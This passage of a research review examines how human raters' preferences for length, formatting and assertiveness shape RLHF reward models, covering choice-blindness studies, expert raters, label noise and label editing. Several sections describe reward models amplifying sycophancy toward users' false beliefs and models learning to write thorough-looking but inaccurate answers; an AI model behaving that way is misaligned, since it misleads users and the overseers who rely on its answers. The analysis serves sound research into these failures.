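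*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a successor dataset, compares the lengths of the two answers in each pair. For general prompts, the preferred answers averaged 1,803 characters and the others 1,659, a difference of 8.7%. The difference was 19.4% for code and 3.6% for prompts in languages other than English. Lengths vary so much that the gap for general prompts is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. These averages don't adjust for quality, so raters may have preferred the longer answers because they were better.

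The average effect can also be small when individual effects are large. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual HelpSteer2 scores, including those from comparisons that the public dataset leaves out because raters disagreed too much. Raters differed over which answer was better in 24% of comparisons, even after the researchers set aside cases with only slight preferences. The researchers read a sample of these disagreements and identified their probable causes. They listed verbosity as a cause in 44% of the sampled cases, format in 32% and errors in 24%, and a case could have several causes.

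These are the researchers' judgements, not the raters' reports, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, if some raters prefer fuller answers and others prefer shorter ones, length can matter a lot to each of them yet barely correlate with their choices on average. Raters in Community Alignment also differed over formatting. Answers in prose instead of lists had a win rate 48 percentage points lower, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred prose.

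Wang and colleagues' sample of justifications contains few disputes between raters, because they dropped comparisons on which raters' labels were widely spread or averaged out to zero. For each remaining comparison, they picked a justification by a rater whose label matched the overall verdict. If raters often disagree about length and format, the comparisons most likely to be decided by style were also the most likely to be missing from the count.

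### Explanations that fit the answers

Better evidence about raters comes from Community Alignment, where some raters explained in writing why they preferred one of four answers. Movva and colleagues derived their features from the answers alone, so the explanations could serve as an independent check on those features.

For 5,000 random pairs, the researchers gave a language model the rater's explanation and descriptions of the four features active in the pair. The model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of them. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random features not active in the pair.

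Raters therefore gave more than stock reasons. Some also openly cited format. One rater, choosing a plan for a cycling trip, wrote that a list made the route easier to read and understand, and the matching feature was the use of an itemised list. Comments like this count against the suspicion that raters always present a taste for formatting as a concern for accuracy.

A third of the explanations matched random features that did not distinguish the two answers, which shows how loosely some explanations fit. If that third would have matched any set of features, then about 41% of the remaining explanations matched because of what was in the answers. Some explanations failed to match because four short descriptions can't cover everything that differs between two answers. A rater who praised the "widest range of interesting content" may have named a real difference that none of the descriptions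 captured.

The test also instructed the model to count a match whenever an explanation and a feature concerned the same subject, even if the rater liked something the feature described as absent. The test didn't use the preference labels, so it can't show that the features raters mentioned influenced their choices. If one pair of stockings had been blue, shoppers would probably have mentioned the colour correctly, but position could still have determined which pair they took.

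A stricter version would use the labels, for example by checking whether raters who praise lists choose them more often than other raters in later comparisons. Chen and colleagues found a result of this kind, though only for one feature, when they showed that people who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less.

### Reasons for an answer the rater did not choose

Wu tested raters' explanations by asking them to explain choices they hadn't made. The method comes from a psychology experiment in which researchers asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness".

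Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed one answer under a heading identifying it as the participant's choice, and asked why they had chosen it. On four of those ten pages, the answer was the one the participant had rejected. The page showed neither the other answer nor a label such as A or B, so participants could catch the swap only by remembering what they had read.

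Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. In one case, a participant had picked an answer explaining that people may have linked Lucifer with the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. After the swap, the page showed an answer stating that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Language models sorted all 200 justifications by what they described, without knowing which swaps participants had detected, and Wu checked the results by hand.

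| What the justification described | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 justifications based on the answer on the page are the clearest cases of reasons made up to fit. Participants who instead based their justification on the answer they had chosen, as happened in 69 cases, evidently remembered their choice, or at least some of what that answer contained, even though they didn't report the swap. One wrote that the answer went into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of the answer they had chosen but not of the one in front of them.

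The 91% also overstates how many swaps people failed to notice. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification said that the participant had not chosen that answer. Someone who noticed, assumed the website had made a mistake and typed something anyway would count as having missed it. Eleven participants objected at least once. Another nine never objected but described the manipulation in the final questionnaire, which brings the share with some awareness to 40%. Some of those nine may have noticed during the task and kept quiet, while others may have worked it out only when they answered the questionnaire. Even the participants who described the swaps afterwards had not objected to most of their own.

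Failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that a rater's original reason was false. Wu asked for a reason only after the swap, so there is no earlier one to compare it with. The participant in the Lucifer example may well have chosen the first answer because it seemed more accurate. Once they believed they had chosen the other answer, they could have applied the same criterion to it and misjudged it. They would then have described what they value correctly while being wrong about this particular answer.

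The study's conditions may have made some swaps easy to miss. Wu excluded only pairs of answers with nearly identical wording, so some remaining pairs may have been very similar. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels just 56.1% of the time, so many choices must have been close. Wu acknowledges that professional raters can often see both answers while explaining their choices.

This result is more useful for interpreting explanations than for judging the raters who write them. Justifications for undetected swaps were as long as ordinary ones and took about as long to write, so a developer can't conclude that a specific comment describes how the rater decided just because it is fluent. A developer would learn little from the 71 generic justifications, such as one that just called the response good, even if they were sincere. Coding the explanations from unswapped comparisons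 in the same way would show whether raters are usually that vague or became vague because something seemed wrong.

### Choices without a settled preference

An explanation can also fail because the rater had no settled preference to explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is common in the data developers use for training. They draw on research on surveys and decisions, which describes both non-attitudes (answers people give despite having no opinion on the question) and constructed preferences (preferences people form on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind).

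Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, and found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

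The 44 cases show that such reversals happen, but they don't show how often. The paper also reports that 136 of 683 closely matched pairs in PRISM, about a fifth, received inconsistent scores. But fewer than half of those 136 pairs involved the same answer, and giving different scores to different answers isn't inconsistent. Even identical answers can deserve different scores, because PRISM participants rated several answers side by side. A plain greeting might get a high score next to a broken reply and a low one next to a warmer greeting.

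The paper's best-known figure comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. For each person $a$ and each theme $t$, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio:

$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

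A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection of all their ratings. A low ratio means the ratings within a theme are more alike. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts.

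This shows that the choice of raters affects the labels, but not that the filtered labels are closer to what people think. The ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their own judgements. Someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a 95 gets a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes a request for methods from a request for help gets a higher one, despite reading more carefully. Strict raters may also get low ratios partly because their scores for harmful themes bunch near the top of the scale.

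In a simulation in the paper's appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and compared their majority verdict with the full pool's. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Two groups that differ in strictness would produce changes in both directions, whichever group had the better-formed opinions. The researchers say it is still unclear whether filtering would improve a reward model.

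Ghafouri and colleagues tested consistency more directly by asking people to rate the harm of pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. For three such pairs, 71% of people's ratings differed by 15 points or less, and 17% differed by more than 30. One person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The test covered ratings of prompts rather than choices between answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one of two answers is clearly better.

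When raters construct their preferences as they rate, a developer could rely on an honest reason to explain one label, but not as a criterion that the rater will apply again. The person who rated the answer about Kanye West might have called it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Both reasons could accurately report what the person was thinking at the time, but neither would predict the next rating.

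This is most likely in close comparisons, and the usual interface hides it by requiring raters to pick a winner. The HelpSteer2 raters could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie. In 22% of comparisons, their labels cancelled out to an overall preference of zero. Some raters commented that the two answers were equally good, even though they had just had to mark one as better. Wang and colleagues left these comments out of the processed set of justifications, along with all others in which the rater didn't name a winner.

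## Why style can outweigh facts for a rater who cares about accuracy

In the lens model, a rater who can't check the facts is right to give style some weight if good style tends to accompany accuracy. If a rater checks facts poorly, style can even deserve more weight than the rater's own fact-check.

### How much weight a style cue deserves

An invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose a rater cares only about an answer's quality, which here means its accuracy. Across answers, quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The rater can't observe it directly but has two imperfect readings of it:

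$$f = q + e_f \qquad\qquad s = q + e_s$$

Here $q$ is the true quality, $f$ is the rater's impression after checking the facts, and $s$ is a style cue, such as how thorough the answer looks. The errors $e_f$ and $e_s$ are independent of each other and of $q$, and all three are normally distributed. The rater is a poor fact-checker, so $e_f$ has a variance of 4, while $e_s$ has a variance of 1 because style is a better guide to quality.

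The best estimate weights each reading by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The first 1 in the denominator is the precision of the rater's starting assumption that the answer is average:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\frac{1}{4} f + 1 \cdot s}{1 + \frac{1}{4} + 1} \approx 0.11 f + 0.44 s$$

The style cue gets four times the weight of the fact-check, although the rater has no interest in style. A researcher who regressed this rater's estimates on the answers' true quality and the style cue would recover the same two weights, and could easily and wrongly conclude that the rater cares mostly about style.

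The weights depend on how well the rater can check facts. If the variance of $e_f$ fell from 4 to 0.25, the best weights would be 0.67 for the fact-check and 0.17 for style. The rater would then seem to care mostly about facts, even though their values hadn't changed.

Now suppose developers train models on labels from many such raters. The models learn to write answers that look thorough whether or not they are accurate, and the variance of $e_s$ rises from 1 to 9. The best weights become 0.18 for the fact-check and 0.08 for style, but the rater can't tell that anything has changed and keeps using the old weights. The table shows how often different strategies would pick the more accurate of two answers.

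| Strategy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights (0.11 and 0.44) | 77% | 62% |
| Best weights at the time | 77% | 67% |
| Fact-check alone | 65% | 65% |
| Style alone | 75% | 60% |

Before models are trained to produce polish, the rater's original weights on style and facts are the best available. Afterwards, a rater who keeps those weights does slightly worse than one who ignores style, because polish now varies for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as when one company trains its model harder to produce it. If every answer gained the same amount of polish, comparisons wouldn't change, because only the difference between two answers counts.

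### Lawyers and reversed lengths

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which they set by telling the model how thorough, precise and nuanced to be. When 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience compared pairs of answers from different levels, they chose the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. That answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have picked the higher-level one far more often.

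The researchers then had the model rewrite the lower-quality answers to be longer than the "excellent" answers they were paired with. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, having already judged the same excellent answers against the shorter originals. They chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the rewrite.

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter now hurt them:

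$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L$$

$L$ is the contribution of length, in percentage points, and $Q$ is the contribution of everything else. Solving the equations gives 13.3 for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent answers' original advantage over chance. With only twelve lawyers, the estimate is rough, and the 95% range for $Q$ runs from 0.7 to 13.2.

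The lawyers may have been right to change their minds. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and risks, so rewriting the weaker answers may have improved them. Yang and colleagues accept that their design can't distinguish a bias towards length from a preference for better content.

### Whether style has value of its own

Raters may also want length and formatting for their own sake, or because these features help the reader. If so, part of the weight raters give to style is a preference that developers should respect.

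One version of this argument treats length as a by-product of information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides the quality that determines an answer's win rate into two parts. "Desirability" is how trustworthy the answer is, including whether it is correct, consistent and inoffensive, and doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is how much information the answer contains. The paper measures it by conditional entropy, which tends to rise with word count.

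GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers in most of the tests. An answer repeated three times lost to a single copy, so GPT-4 wasn't rewarding length alone. Instructions to pad an answer with loosely related details also lowered its win rate, while instructions to be detailed raised it.

In a smaller test, human judges compared GPT-4's answers under three instructions with its ordinary answers, and then with reference answers in the same 200-word length range. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the instructed answers won.

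| Instruction | Against ordinary answers | Against answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 29.6 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 58.9 |

Matching the lengths removed nearly half of the detailed answers' advantage over chance. Hu and colleagues treat this as removing a bias. But they also say that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, so matching lengths also removes information that readers may reasonably want.

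A more serious gap in their split is that conditional entropy, like Chen and colleagues' count of numbers and names, doesn't depend on whether the information is true. The experiments also can't show how much extra detail makes up for a plain factual mistake, because none of the instructions asked GPT-4 to make one.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues more broadly that style is part of the value of information. People buy new books that retell familiar stories, and users get value from a model that is more enjoyable to use. Lambert credits the high ranking of Meta's Llama 3 models on Chatbot Arena to their personality, which was more succinct and clever than that of other models at the time.

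Lambert also writes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, and that some developers trained so hard for chat ratings that their models got worse at mathematics or coding. An answer can be longer without being more informative. In Lambert's example, two versions of Tülu 3, an openly released model, explain RLHF with similar information, but the version with preference training uses more words, headings and lists.

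Some experts cite detail more often than accuracy when they explain their choices. MedArena is a site where clinicians ask medical questions and vote between answers from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the reasons that clinicians gave for 153 of their 1,571 votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. These figures don't show that the clinicians would accept a dangerous mistake in exchange for more detail, because a clinician would have had no reason to mention accuracy if both answers seemed correct.

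The dispute partly depends on whom the rater is choosing for. Users who vote on answers to their own questions are entitled to prefer a well-organised one, even if it is somewhat less complete. Paid raters who are told to put truth first are judging for other people, so their own taste in formatting should count for less. In both cases, it matters whether the rater would stand by the choice after learning about the mistakes. Someone who picked the long answer about summer because it seemed more accurate would presumably want to change their vote.

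### Scoring accuracy separately

If style affects labels because raters have to combine several qualities into a single verdict, they might do better by scoring each quality separately. Wu and Aji tested this on their answers with planted errors. They asked the crowd, the experts and GPT-4 to compare each pair on accuracy, helpfulness and language instead of overall quality.

The table shows a short, correct answer's expected share of wins against a long answer with several minor factual errors, calculated from the Elo ratings.

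| Judges | Judging overall quality | Judging accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 41% | 40% |
| Experts | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 72% |

Asking GPT-4 about accuracy alone reversed its verdict, so it could evidently detect many of the errors but had given more weight to length. The crowd's verdict hardly changed, and Wu and Aji report no significant improvement in crowd ratings overall. Asking about accuracy separately can't help raters who lack the information to judge it.

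The crowd's accuracy ratings barely distinguished a short, correct answer from a short one with several major errors. The ratings imply that the crowd would call the correct answer more accurate only 51% of the time, compared with 81% for the experts and 91% for GPT-4.

Length also affected the accuracy ratings when neither answer contained an error. The crowd's ratings favoured the long, correct answer over the short, correct one by 63% to 37%, and the experts' by 69% to 31%. A taste for detail can't explain this if the raters judged only accuracy, as asked. But the comparison with GPT-4 isn't entirely fair to the human raters. They saw the questions about all three qualities on one screen, which makes a halo effect more likely, while GPT-4 judged each quality in an independent query.

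Lawyers in the *JudgmentBench* study also did worse with separate criteria. They chose between answers and also scored single answers against checklists that legal experts had written for each task. The total checklist scores put the higher-quality answer ahead 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for overall choices. Checklist scoring also took longer, with a median of 4.73 minutes per judgment instead of 1.92. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

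This result seems to favour overall choices, but the checklists may have done badly partly because they gave lawyers less opportunity to use length, which happened to favour the excellent answer. Under Yang and colleagues' assumption, lawyers making overall choices would have chosen the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if length had favoured neither side. That is close to the checklists' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of comparisons.

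### Experts, time and search tools

In the invented example, a rater who checks facts better gives less weight to style. Studies of experts broadly fit this prediction, but they seldom compare experts with other raters on the same answers.

The clearest result for length comes from *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, in which Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena. On that site, 102 researchers chose between answers to scientific questions from 23 models and could consult the cited sources. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, a difference that could be due to chance. An answer with more content that its rival lacked was 4.2 points more likely to win.

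The researchers seem to have rewarded what a longer answer added rather than its length. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, the longer answer had an advantage of about six points, though that figure isn't directly comparable to SciArena's because the Chatbot Arena regression didn't control for content. SciArena also converts every answer to a standard format, which leaves less style for voters to respond to (*SciArena*, 2025).

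The estimated effect of citations depends heavily on what else a regression includes. *SciArena* reports a small positive weight for the number of citations. Hou and colleagues, who held the variety of sources constant, found that more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, while more varied sources raised it by 1.8 points. Extra citations to the same few papers may add clutter but no support. Experts in other settings may be less discerning. *OmniScientist* (2025), which describes a platform for human and AI scientists, reports that literature reviews with more citations consistently won more votes, and interprets the number of citations as a visual signal of authority.

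Formatting still mattered to the clinicians. The answers they preferred were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters versus 3,804 for the others, but length had almost no weight once Wu and colleagues controlled for formatting, citations and the models' strengths. Bold text and lists remained significant. Busy clinicians may find answers with these features easier to use, however expert they are.

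Expertise can also change what a rater sees in an answer. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowdworkers judged replies to people describing their troubles. At least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations with replies that experts considered dismissive, but no two experts disagreed in that way.

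Depth of knowledge matters even among experts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases in which an LLM judge had disagreed with them about whether an answer was relevant. They could keep their verdict, adopt the model's or call the difference subjective. Experts with deep knowledge of the topic and those with less specific expertise both kept their verdicts in 15% to 17% of cases. But the less specialised group adopted the model's verdict significantly more often, while the specialists tended to call the difference subjective.

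Fact-checking is slow. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), paid online raters judged 1,918 single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The raters could search the web and only had to decide whether each sentence was accurate. They agreed with high-quality reference judgments 75.1% of the time and judged about 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, checking two ten-sentence answers would take 48 minutes, while Hosking and colleagues' raters typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers.

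Raters from the same pool reached 82.7% in a later round. They had more practice by then, but that may not be the only reason, because they also spent nearly twice as long on each sentence, averaging 13 an hour.

On 280 difficult sentences, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, and raters shown search results and quotations selected by an AI system were right 73.3% of the time. Adding the system's reasoning and verdicts removed the overall benefit. Raters did better when the system was right but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. In the later round, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the verdicts with reasoning and confidence scores lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues note that when raters rely too much on such help, they are often making a rational choice to accept lower accuracy in order to save effort. This could plausibly also explain why raters rely on style.

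There is less evidence about stricter instructions. HelpSteer2 used strict guidelines but had no comparison group with looser ones, and Hosking and colleagues' raters missed most factual errors despite instructions to look facts up. Instructions can also have little effect on language models. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence to the prompts of four LLM judges telling them not to favour length, at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same.

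### How to tell the explanations apart

A rater who cares about accuracy could still give style a large weight for any of three reasons. The rater may use style as evidence about facts that would take too long to check. The halo effect may cause a good overall impression to raise the accuracy score, whether or not style is good evidence. Or the rater may judge accuracy correctly but prefer the better-presented answer because they value style itself. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the task.

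| Change to the task | Costly checking | Halo effect | Taste for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters score accuracy alone | Style raises scores mainly when facts are hard to check | Style raises scores even when facts are easy to check | Style doesn't affect scores |
| Raters learn from feedback that style doesn't predict accuracy | The effect on accuracy scores disappears | The effect on accuracy scores remains | Raters still choose the better-presented answer |
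| Raters see a reliable verdict on every claim | Style stops affecting choices | Accuracy scores still lean towards the answer that raters like | Style still affects choices |

Existing studies cover only parts of this table. Wu and Aji's raters gave longer answers higher accuracy scores when both answers were correct, so taste can't be the whole explanation. Some of the planted errors were absurd, so the facts weren't always hard to check. That points towards the halo effect, but crowdworkers might also have skimmed the answers to save effort and judged them by length. Hosking and colleagues' mismatched answers are stronger evidence of a halo, because raters marked more factual errors in answers that were merely off topic.

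The second change would be easy to make in the lawyers' experiment. After each choice, researchers could tell some lawyers which answer came from the higher quality level. The longer answer would be the better one exactly half the time. If length stopped affecting the lawyers' choices, they had probably been using it as evidence. If length still affected them, a halo effect or a real preference for longer work would be more likely, and asking the lawyers to score accuracy alone would help tell those two apart.

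## What reward models learn from these labels

Training uses only the labels, so a reward model learns the same weight for style whether raters treat style as evidence of accuracy, are influenced by a halo effect or like well-presented answers. Instructions to raters can therefore affect the reward model only by changing which answers the raters choose.

### How training enlarges a small weight

Developers usually train a language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the way it wrote before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this trade-off:

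$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_\beta(y \mid x)$ is the probability after training. The reward is $r(x,y)$, and $\beta$ is how much weight training gives to a high reward relative to staying close to the original model. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

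Suppose a model writes half its answers in a thorough-looking style and half in an equally accurate plain style, and raters weakly prefer the thorough-looking answers, picking them 55% of the time. The reward model then scores those answers about 0.20 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 0.55 / 0.45, and training multiplies the odds of the thorough-looking style by $e^{0.20\beta}$.

| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Share of thorough-looking answers |
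|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

At a strength of 1, the model uses the style exactly as often as raters chose it. At 20, it hardly ever writes plainly, although raters chose the plain answer 45% of the time. The training runs in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) nominally used a strength of 50, though the scale of the reward also matters and real training only approximates the formula.

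The effect is milder when developers use the reward model only to pick the best of several answers. If the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of 1 across answers, a 0.20 lead for thorough-looking answers raises their share of the selected answers from 50% to just over 60% when each is chosen from 64 candidates.

If raters reward accuracy, training also increases the weight on it. But in Shapira and colleagues' formula, a behaviour changes little when the original model nearly always or nearly never shows it. This training can't teach a model a fact it never gets right, but almost any model can write longer answers.

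Shapira and colleagues also work out when labels will produce a reward for sycophancy. Take all the pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when this quantity is positive:

$$B(x) = \text{average of } \log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}$$

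Because $B$ is an average of log-odds, a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. If the agreeing answer had a 55% chance of being preferred in nine pairs and a 10% chance in a tenth, $B$ would be about −0.04, and the reward model would slightly favour correction.

To test how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made endorsement more common. On the remaining prompts, which were the majority, it made endorsement rarer.

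### Reward models and people on the same pairs

Those tests measured the reward models' scores but didn't ask people to judge the same answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did both in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. For each of five features, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and rewrote the answers to be longer, more structured, more agreeable, vaguer or heavier in jargon. It then rewrote each result to remove the added feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that both would have any side effects of rewriting.

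Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The vague answers were about research on language processing, so three of the researchers judged those themselves. The four reward models were open models from 2024, built on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 and trained on a collection of preference data called Skywork.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The reward models also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, roughly as often as people did. They chose the agreeable answer slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. Three LLM judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

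People's dislike of the longer versions is consistent with the many studies in which people prefer longer answers. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is likely to produce padding. Ordinary long answers often contain more information. The reward models seem to have learned to favour length without learning to distinguish padding from added information.

Part of the gap arises because Bharadwaj and colleagues recorded only which answer the reward model scored higher, not by how much. A reward model that had correctly learned a 55% preference for lists would score the list slightly higher in every otherwise identical pair, so it would count as choosing the list 100% of the time. A majority of three raters with the same preference would choose it only 57% of the time. This can't explain the gap for length or jargon, though, because most people rejected the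 longer and jargon-heavy versions. The human figures are also rough, because about 90 pairs per feature had a clear majority, which gives the 33.7% a margin of error of about ten points either way.

### What raters contribute and what the model adds

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these tendencies in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer was structured, it was labeled the preferred one 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

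The jargon figures suggest that the reward models had not simply exaggerated the labels. Jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training data and slightly less than half the time with the reward models, but only 20.9% of the time with people who saw it added to an otherwise similar answer. In ordinary answers, technical terms probably accompany expertise or detail that raters want, so a reward model can fit the labels well by crediting the terms themselves. LMSYS's regression did the same with lists when it left out length. If so, the problem is that the answers raters compared seldom separated jargon from substance, not that raters rewarded jargon or that the model fitted their labels poorly.

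The reward models' preference for longer answers is harder to trace to the labels. The correlation between length and winning was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people tended to reject the longer version. The Skywork collection also includes OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter such biases. Something other than longer answers winning more often must have contributed to the preference.

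Some of a reward model's preferences may come from the language model that developers built it from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found lasting differences between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, even when they were trained on identical data. It traces these differences to the probabilities that the base models already assigned to words. The paper studied only values, but reward models could also inherit preferences about style, such as length.

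In a more direct test, Wu randomly swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained two kinds of reward model, one built on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and the other on Gemma 2 (2 billion). Wu did not change the test labels.

Wu measured the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected one's. Wu estimated from a fitted curve that the margin would halve with 16.3% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs ranked in the right order, fell much more slowly. It dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

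A little arithmetic explains the difference. If an answer should win with probability $p$ and a share $s$ of labels is swapped at random, it wins in the corrupted data with probability:

$$p' = (1 - 2s)\,p + s$$

With $p$ at 0.8 and $s$ at 0.3, the answer still wins 62% of the time, so a good reward model will rank it first. But its log-odds, which determine the margin, fall from 1.39 to 0.49. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss this large loss of signal.

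Wu also reports that the correlation between reward and length grew from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 at 50% corruption, but this compares two different statistics. The 0.16 is an ordinary correlation, which rose to 0.29 at 30% corruption and fell back to 0.15 at 50%. The 0.39 is a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. At 50% corruption the labels contain no information, so the tendency to rank longer answers higher presumably came from the model or the training procedure rather than from raters. The scores had also shrunk towards zero by then, so very small differences determined their order.

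The swaps were artificial, and ordinary labelling doesn't reverse choices at random. Random swaps shrink every weight, whereas a taste that many raters share adds its own weight. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing those with the smallest margins, the signal nearly vanished, but swapping those with the largest margins left most of it intact. That is worrying if raters are least reliable in close comparisons, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. But the thresholds of 16.3% and 32.6% don't measure how many real labels are wrong, or how many wrong ones a larger reward model could tolerate.

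### Whether preference training makes answers more assertive

An early hint that it does comes from Hosking and colleagues, who found that Llama 2 13B was more assertive than Command 52B at equal quality. Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF, using a reward model to score answers that Llama 2 wrote during training, while Cohere fine-tuned Command directly on preference scores. Hosking and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

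They call this evidence preliminary, and the comparison is badly confounded. The two models came from different companies and differed in size and training data. Both had also learned from preferences in some form, so the study compares two uses of preference data and includes no model trained without it.

Movva and colleagues found that in the HH-RLHF preference labels, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points. They warn that a model trained on these labels could learn to avoid uncertainty altogether, even though the raters may only have wanted help where it was possible.

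Later experiments on small open models had mixed results. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. After standard DPO on HH-RLHF, a model gave confident false answers to 7.72% of factual test questions, compared with 7.32% after training on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. The source of the labels made only a small difference, and the comparison doesn't show how the model would have answered without preference training.

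Lamparth and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B before and after training it with Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 reward model. The model's stated confidence and its accuracy on trivia questions did not change. This counts against a general rule that optimising for preferences makes models overconfident. However, they started from a version that Meta had already trained as an assistant, and it may have become more assertive then.

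### Changing the labels

If the labels are the problem, developers can edit them. Movva and colleagues tried this with the Chatbot Arena votes they had found against proper refusals. They first trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B on the unedited data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

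The researchers then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which their refusal feature was strongest. Safety accuracy rose by 37 percentage points (reported in the paper as 37%) to 46.2%, so the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Its scores in other areas, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change detectably.

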